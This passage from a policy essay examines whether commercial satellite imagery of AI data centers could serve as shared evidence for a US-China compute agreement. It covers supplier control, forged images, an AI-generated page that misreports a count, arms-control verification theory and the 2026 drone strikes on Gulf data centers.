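Chinese companies are the one large source of satellite images that Washington can't ask to withhold them. China Siwei, a state-owned operator, advertises images at 30-centimeter resolution, which would be enough to count the chillers at a Texas data center. MizarVision, another Chinese company, published pictures of American military activity during the war. In May 2026 the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran. According to CJR, MizarVision was one of them. An American institute would probably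 be barred from buying from these firms now, so Washington can discourage Americans from using even images it can't block.

| Source | Who could withhold its images | What it shows of a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Planet, Vantor | US government, by order or request | Planet: construction almost daily, and more detail in its sharper images. Vantor: individual cooling units |
| Airbus | European governments | Individual cooling units, generators, substations |
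| Sentinel-2 | European Union | Cleared land, roofs, the outline of a campus |
| Chinese operators | Chinese government | Probably individual cooling units |

Governments are also buying their own satellites. Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, says in Asianet Newsable's *Planet Labs CEO Says Geopolitical Shifts, AI Are Reshaping Space Business* that Japan has agreed to buy some, Germany is paying for a separate fleet and Planet is developing systems for Sweden. Planet builds and launches the satellites, then hands over control. This will make it harder for any one government to cut off the others' access to imagery, but the governments will own the images and may keep them secret.

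Other changes reduce the public supply of images. The Trump administration has defunded the next satellite in the Landsat series, whose free archive helped Lewis clear the cotton mill at Hasakah of suspicion, and has told NASA to study handing the mission to private companies. Common Space, a nonprofit whose cofounder once worked for Maxar, still has to raise the money for a satellite it wants to launch for journalists and aid groups. It is looking for a country outside American control in which to base the satellite.

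### Is it public if one side can switch it off?

During a blackout, Washington would still know just as much about Horinger from its own spy satellites, and Beijing just as much about Memphis, but neither could point to a picture that the other had also seen.

The agreement in the earlier example of two states and one public report could survive even if a cheating state could sometimes suppress the report and everyone treated a missing report as clean. In that example, cheating has a 60 percent chance of producing a suspicious report, and restraint remains the better choice unless the cheating state can suppress the report about two times in three. A state that controlled only one of several suppliers could rarely do that.

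The states could instead agree to treat a missing report as suspicious, which would remove the incentive to suppress one. But operators withheld images in 2026 because of a war unrelated to data centers. If unrelated events blocked the report in one period out of ten, the agreement would be worth about 1.74 to each side, compared with 2.05 before, because honest states would race more often. A better rule would be to ask a second supplier for the missing image before drawing any conclusion.

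Selective release is more harmful than a complete blackout. Early in the war, Vantor gave the press high-resolution images of the region, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. Each picture may have been accurate, but if a company or its government chooses which ones to release, viewers cannot tell from the absence of pictures of American damage whether there was any. A database that could get images of Chinese sites but not American ones would have the same defect, and Beijing would be right to reject it as a basis for comparison.

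Iran published satellite pictures of more than a hundred strikes on sites controlled by the United States and its partners. *Washington Post* reporters compared them with older Planet images and new, less detailed Sentinel images and found no sign of forgery. They counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, including ten structures that Iran's pictures didn't show. The total was far higher than officials had acknowledged. Iran had reason to exaggerate, but its evidence was credible because reporters could check it against images that neither side in the war controlled.

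Satellite evidence about a data center can reasonably be considered public as long as someone outside the control of the government under suspicion can take the same picture and others can check it. Large sites in the United States and China currently meet this test, since European and Chinese satellites can photograph Texas, and American and European ones can photograph Inner Mongolia. Access to images of a site in the Emirates is less secure because the United States and the European Union have both restricted images of parts of the region. An analyst studying such a site might be left with Chinese pictures and little recent imagery to compare them with.

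Images are much harder to suppress once they have been published. Planet could withhold new images, but it couldn't recall the ones that newspapers had printed in early March. An institute that publishes dated images of every site each month leaves a government less to suppress, which is a good reason to keep copies in several countries.

Two governments that wanted to rely on such evidence could also promise not to interfere with it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for each other's spy satellites in their 1972 nuclear agreements. A similar clause for commercial images of declared data centers would be a small burden in peacetime, but each government would be tempted to break it in a war.

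## Getting rival governments to accept the same finding

Two governments can be said to share a finding about a data center only if both have seen it, both find it credible, and each knows that the other has seen it and finds it credible. Having several satellite companies to buy from keeps images available, but it doesn't lead Beijing to trust an American institute or Washington to trust a Chinese one.

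### Knowing that the rival has read it

Washington can't learn from Epoch AI's website traffic whether anyone in the Chinese foreign ministry has read the page on Horinger. Officials usually reveal that they have read an analysis by responding to it. When Iran's UN mission said that the suspicious vehicles at Sanjarian belonged to a television crew, it showed that Iran had studied the American analysis. A Chinese correction to the Horinger estimate would likewise show that Beijing had read it. But Beijing has reasons not to issue one, because a correction would reveal facts and imply that the source is worth answering.

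The easiest solution is for one delegation to hand the other a dated copy of the finding at a meeting. Each side then knows that the other has it, without press coverage.

A state cannot easily tell whether its rival believes a finding, because a government caught cheating would deny it whether or not it believed it. If the two states agreed beforehand which reports would count and what each would do when one appeared, neither would need to know what the other privately thinks.

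### Calculations that a rival can rerun

Epoch AI publishes its formulas, a spreadsheet of the errors in its cooling model, and a notebook of working code for its estimate of how much of the world's AI computing it has found, so a reader who distrusts its analysts can still check the arithmetic.

Anyone who disputes an input to an estimate can change it and recalculate. Epoch AI estimates 170 MW for Horinger by assuming that the racks are about 76 percent full. A Chinese engineer who knew that they were half empty could put in 50 percent and get 112 MW. The two governments would then disagree only about how full the racks are, which Huawei could settle by opening its halls or sharing its electricity bills.

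Leading sellers of satellite images forbid customers to resell them, according to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, so anyone who doubts a finding and wants to see the original file has to buy it. Sellers also vet customers to comply with export controls, and some might turn away a Chinese institute. China could photograph the site with its own satellites, which would be a better test because it wouldn't depend on an American or European supplier. Analysts can make a finding easier to check by listing the satellite, the time and the seller's catalogue number for every image.

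Publishing the calculations also exposes mistakes, such as the Omaha caption that seems to attribute the cooling of two Google buildings to one. This is embarrassing for Epoch AI, but the same mistake in a secret estimate could have gone uncorrected for years.

### Who did the work and who paid

The Federation of American Scientists discloses in its report that a fellowship at GovAI, an AI policy research organization, funded the work. This disclosure is good practice, but a Chinese official might still be wary. The report recommends that policymakers use satellite images for "competition analysis" and calls them particularly useful for watching less open countries, naming China first. It also recommends that international organizations use the images to verify future agreements. A Chinese official could fairly wonder whether competition or verification was the main purpose.

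Witjes and Olbrich question the favorable account of satellite images as a source of "global transparency" and examine the ties between the US government, the companies that sell images and the outside groups that use them. The government licenses the American sellers and is among their biggest customers, so an analyst who is independent of the government may still rely on a supplier that isn't.

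An analyst's nationality and funding probably matter more in choosing what to measure than in any single measurement, which others can repeat. An analyst who published only accurate estimates could still mislead by looking only at one country's sites. Epoch AI's database includes few Chinese sites and reveals far more about the United States, so American officials have more reason to object to its coverage than Chinese officials do.

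Selling the analysis creates a different problem, because estimates like SemiAnalysis's would remain private signals even if both governments subscribed. The governments could fix this by buying the report jointly or by asking the firm to tell each that the other was a client. They would also want to know who the firm's other large clients were.

### Forged and altered pictures

On February 28, 2026, the first day of American strikes on Iran, the Chinese company MizarVision posted a color picture of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base. It closely resembled an image that Vantor had released earlier that day from WorldView-1, a satellite that records only in black and white. Stephen Wood of Vantor told SpaceNews that MizarVision had used an AI program to color Vantor's image, and that he had never seen anyone digitally alter one of Vantor's images without permission.

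The *Tehran Times* posted a picture that seemed to show a wrecked American radar base in Qatar, but fact-checkers found that it was a Google Earth image of an American base in Bahrain, altered with AI. After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, in January, news reports carried a picture with AI-generated smoke and fire. A Vantor satellite had photographed the airport that day, so the company could tell that the fake showed a different airport.

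An analyst can test a suspicious image in several ways:

- Compare it with a picture of the same place from another supplier, or with radar.
- Ask the seller for the original file and its metadata, which record the sensor, the time and the exact location.
- Trace the chain of custody, meaning everyone who handled the file between the satellite and the reader.
- Check the satellite's published orbit to see whether it could have been overhead at the stated time.

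The people who told SpaceNews that fakes are easy to expose mostly work for companies that sell satellite images or analysis. Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington who has studied faked satellite images since at least 2020, is less confident. He expects methods that look for visual flaws to become less reliable as the fakes improve, and says that seeing an image no longer guarantees that people will believe it.

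Unlike a fire, a building stays in place, so anyone could expose a faked image of a data center by taking a new picture the following week. Evidence that a site is running is far easier to fake. A forger could add the colored ghosts that moving fans leave in satellite images by changing only a few pixels, and a picture from another day couldn't disprove them. Software that colors or sharpens images could also add or remove these ghosts by accident. To check this kind of evidence, the two governments would need the seller's original file.

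The possibility of forgery also gives a guilty government an excuse. Iran didn't claim in 2002 that the pictures of Natanz were fake. Few people would have believed such a claim then, but it would be more plausible today. The best protection is to have two suppliers in different countries photograph the same site within a few days of each other.

### A count credited to the Federation

A false finding can spread without a forged image. gentic.news' *Satellite Data Reveals 37 New AI Data Center Sites Under Construction Globally*, a page labeled "AI-Generated," says that the Federation of American Scientists found 37 new sites in 12 countries with a total capacity of more than 48 GW. It lists 18 sites in the United States and six in China, and attributes seven to Google, the most of any company.

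The Federation of American Scientists published a report with two case studies, Khazna's site in Ajman and xAI's first site in Memphis. The report gives no global count or total in gigawatts, and it says satellite images are not well suited to finding data centers from scratch, which a worldwide count would require. The Federation could have published a count elsewhere, but the numbers on the page make that hard to believe. The page lists the largest site at 1.2 GW, so even if all 37 were that large, they would total 44.4 GW, less than the 48 GW claimed.

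Other figures on the page look more convincing. The country counts add up to 37, and so do the company counts once the 18 sites without a known owner are included. The page is labeled as fact-checked and drawn from "1 verified source", and it credits the Federation after nearly every claim. A hurried official could easily copy the six Chinese sites into a briefing on China's data centers and cite a respected American institution as the source.

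This goes well beyond the exaggerated retelling of the Hami silo count, where the number at least came from the analysts. Two governments could read different automated summaries and each believe they had read the same report. They would avoid this by citing only the original document, with its date and version, and an institute could help by keeping every version at a permanent address.

### What published images have changed

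Researchers have studied how commercial satellite images affect public opinion more directly than how they affect governments. In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) ran survey experiments that gave people different information and compared their opinions afterward. They found that the images can shift public opinion and, depending on what they show, weaken or strengthen the effect of similar information from the government.

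After meeting Kim Jong-un in 2018, Donald Trump tweeted that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news reports carried commercial satellite images that identified 13 hidden missile bases there. In early 2019, more images showed North Korea rebuilding a missile site it had partly dismantled, and Trump acknowledged that the country had expanded its arsenal. Like the pictures of the Chinese silos, these images embarrassed a leader without proving a breach, since the missile work may not have broken the terms of the summit.

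The argument is that images influence the public and the public then influences its leaders, but the experiments test only the first step. For the second, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos cite other work showing that public preferences can shape what democratic leaders do. This step is much weaker in China, where the government has more control over what the public reads and faces no competitive elections. A picture of a data center in Memphis might therefore put more pressure on Washington than a picture of one in Horinger would put on Beijing.

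Publicity can also make a dispute harder to settle. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China’s missile program* notes that the Kennedy administration could keep the early days of the Cuban missile crisis secret because the government controlled the pictures. This gave Kennedy time to think before he had to respond in public, and he would have had much less if a private institute had published images of the Soviet missile sites first.

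None of this shows that published images have ever made a state stop building something. Governments have acknowledged facts, as Iran did about Natanz, or changed how openly they talked, as the State Department did. But they also faced other pressures, and researchers seldom study images that governments ignored.

### When monitoring helps an attacker

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. A state won't accept limits unless it can see whether its rival is keeping them. But monitoring that shows this may also help the state attack or outbuild the rival.

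They distinguish two kinds of agreement. In a "closed deal," each state relies on its own means, such as spies and satellites. In an "open deal," the monitored state cooperates, for instance by admitting inspectors. A closed deal works if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the chance in each period that the rival detects secret building, and λ is the chance that one period of secret building succeeds. S is the total value the agreement creates, G is what a government gains if its cheating succeeds, k is the cost of trying, and δ is the discount factor. The left side is what a government that cheats risks losing, and the right side is its incentive to cheat.

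To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose δ is 0.9, S is 2, G is 6 and k is 0.1. If secret building has a 10 percent chance of success per period, the rival must be able to detect it at least 16 percent of the time. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the rival must be able to detect it at least 43 percent of the time. Faster construction therefore requires much better monitoring, which is worrying given how fast xAI equipped Colossus 2.

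Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms. They say that a modest rate wouldn't change their results, but that higher rates make a deal harder to sustain. Estimates of data centers are so uncertain that false alarms may be a large part of the problem.

A state that can't monitor its rival well enough by its own means needs an agreement that opens the rival to monitoring. That monitoring must not reveal so much that the state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman find that this condition wasn't met in Iraq in the 1990s. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security service that had hidden his weapons programs, but that service also protected him, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections even though it had suspended the programs by 1996, and American officials took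 the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

Governments could monitor compliance with the naval treaties between the world wars without inspections, because battleships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in open dockyards, where spies and reporters could see them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes.

A large data center is as conspicuous as a battleship, but like an aircraft factory it has many lawful uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places it between missile silos, which are easy to recognize, and biotechnology, where the same tank may hold beer or a biological weapon. Daley draws partly on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which covers how such mixed uses affect arms control.

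Public satellite images create only a mild trade-off between transparency and security for Washington and Beijing. Each government already has excellent spy satellites, so a picture of the other's cooling towers gives it little it could use in a war. Inspections would be riskier because, as Daley notes, someone checking whether a training run stayed below a limit might also learn how fast a state can mobilize its computers, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings do military work. Images pose a smaller security risk than inspections because they reveal less about compliance.

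### The attacks in the Gulf

Data centers became military targets in 2026. On March 1, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's cloud data centers in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*, Associated Press). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider (*Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Tom's Hardware).

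A second Amazon site in Bahrain was damaged in April, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In September, Amazon still couldn't restore its services in Bahrain and parts of the Emirates.

Iran also used a satellite picture as a threat. In early April, a general in its Revolutionary Guards published a video about OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. The video opened with a blurred satellite view of the site, then switched to sharp night-vision footage, according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) reported that an on-screen message read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight." The Guards threatened the campus with "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked civilian infrastructure in Iran.

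These events seem to support the warning that monitoring reveals targets, which Vaynman also made in the Belfer Center seminar *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. But secrecy didn't protect Amazon, which doesn't usually disclose even how many data centers it has. Iran hit them on the second day of the war. Mike Chapple, a professor of information technology, told the Associated Press that such buildings are massive and hard to hide. A state with drones, agents and access to Chinese satellite images can find one without a research institute's help.

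Epoch AI's public viewer labels the cooling and power equipment at each data center, which lets skeptics check its estimates. The labels could also help an attacker, because a data center cannot run without this equipment and most of it stands outdoors, where a small drone could wreck it. They would add little to what the Iranian government could work out for itself, but they might save a militia or a lone saboteur some effort.

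Public images also pose a danger to those outside the agreement. Coe and Vaynman's model has only two states, and in a pact between Washington and Beijing, neither would learn much of military use from the images. The Emirates, which host American chips within 200 miles of Iran, could lose more, so a monitoring scheme that covered computing power abroad would have to consider them too.

### Whether publication teaches owners to hide

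After the attacks, the Emirates began to consider spreading out the 5 GW AI campus they had planned for one site near Abu Dhabi. Patrika's *ईरान के मिसाइल हमलों से सहम गया यूएई* relays a Reuters report, based on six sources, that the project might become a nationwide network with some facilities underground or in the mountains. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* story, also says officials had raised the idea of building underground, at considerable extra cost.

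Drones prompted these plans, and there is no sign that published images did. Whatever the motive, the effect on an analyst would be the same. Splitting the campus into 100 MW sites would create 50 data centers, all still large enough to spot, while 10 MW sites would number 500 and be near the size at which cooling equipment stops standing out.

It would also be hard to tell whether a government was protecting its computers or cheating on an agreement. American officials mistook defensive secrecy for cheating in Iraq. If China moved AI chips into tunnels because it feared American missiles, Washington might conclude that China was hiding a violation. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting a state build underground as long as it declared the site and its power supply.

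Publication itself might still encourage concealment. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on a "disclosure dilemma," in which a state that reveals its evidence of another state's cheating may lose the ability to detect it again. An owner can learn from Epoch AI's published method that outdoor fans give a site away, and could respond by covering them or choosing a design like Amazon's.

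It is too early to know whether anyone has designed a data center to hide from satellite analysis. Given how long construction takes, few buildings designed since Epoch AI opened its database would be running before mid-2027. Today's owners have little reason to hide, since no limit applies to them and some, like Musk, exaggerate their progress. They would have a reason once a published estimate could lead to a penalty. Hiding heat would still be expensive. If analysts kept their methods secret to make hiding harder, they would lose the readers who find their mistakes.

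### Who should do the looking

Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that tells each side only whether the other is complying. This removes the trade-off in principle, but both states must trust the monitor to report a breach and to keep its other findings from leaking. United Nations inspections in Iraq reportedly failed on the second count, because American intelligence used the inspectors to gather information for its own campaign against Saddam.

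Satellite images make this easier because the monitor needs no access to anyone's buildings. The main remaining question is who would produce a finding that both sides accepted.

| Option | How each side would know the other had the result | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent institutes | Publication, if officials respond to it | They already exist, and anyone can correct them | Few groups, which share people, data and suppliers |
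| Analysts from both countries working together | Both teams sign the same paper | Any disagreement is visible and specific | Each team may face pressure from its own government |
| International imagery unit | It delivers one report to both on the same day | It could ask governments for records | It would take years to set up and could leak |

The Federation of American Scientists points to the IAEA's imagery team as a model for an international unit. The agency's mistake about the cotton mill at Hasakah is a reason not to keep such a unit's findings secret. An AI unit could send both governments the full report, with coordinates and labeled equipment, and publish the estimates and calculations a few weeks later. Each government would then know that the other had seen the same report. Outsiders could still look for errors in the published version, which would help saboteurs less than the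 full report would.

Joint work could begin without a treaty. Daley recommends testing methods together before governments settle into negotiating positions. His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks that would be too slow for AI and proposes short rounds, perhaps starting with unofficial or parallel national exercises. He also wants scenarios agreed in advance, funding disclosed, results independently replicated and margins of error stated.

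In a small first exercise, American and Chinese analysts could each estimate the IT power of the same ten data centers, five in each country, without seeing the other team's work. The owners would then release their meter readings. Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity in only two cases, so even ten would be a large improvement. If its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time, the chance that five or fewer out of ten would be that close is only about 3 percent. A test of ten sites could therefore expose a badly overconfident method, though it couldn't distinguish 80 percent accuracy from 70 percent.

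Governments that agreed on the measurements would still have to decide how much certainty is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed the inspections. Washington and Beijing would likewise have to decide whether estimates for a site limited to 100 MW should count as suspicious at 140 MW or at 200 MW. An opponent of the agreement in either capital could always describe another way to cheat and demand a stricter test.

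Daley worries that these problems make one another worse, because fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restriction leaves more doubt, and the doubt leads the other side to demand more access. He recommends "filterability," which means designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can verify what it revealed beyond the answer to the agreed question. A published satellite estimate partly does this, because Beijing can see which picture and calculation produced the number for Horinger. But Beijing can't control what American intelligence infers by combining that number with other sources.

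The two governments announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. It isn't clear whether data centers or monitoring will be on the agenda, but a joint exercise on ten known sites would suit the dialogue. Neither side would have to accept a limit, admit an inspector or reveal a secret site.
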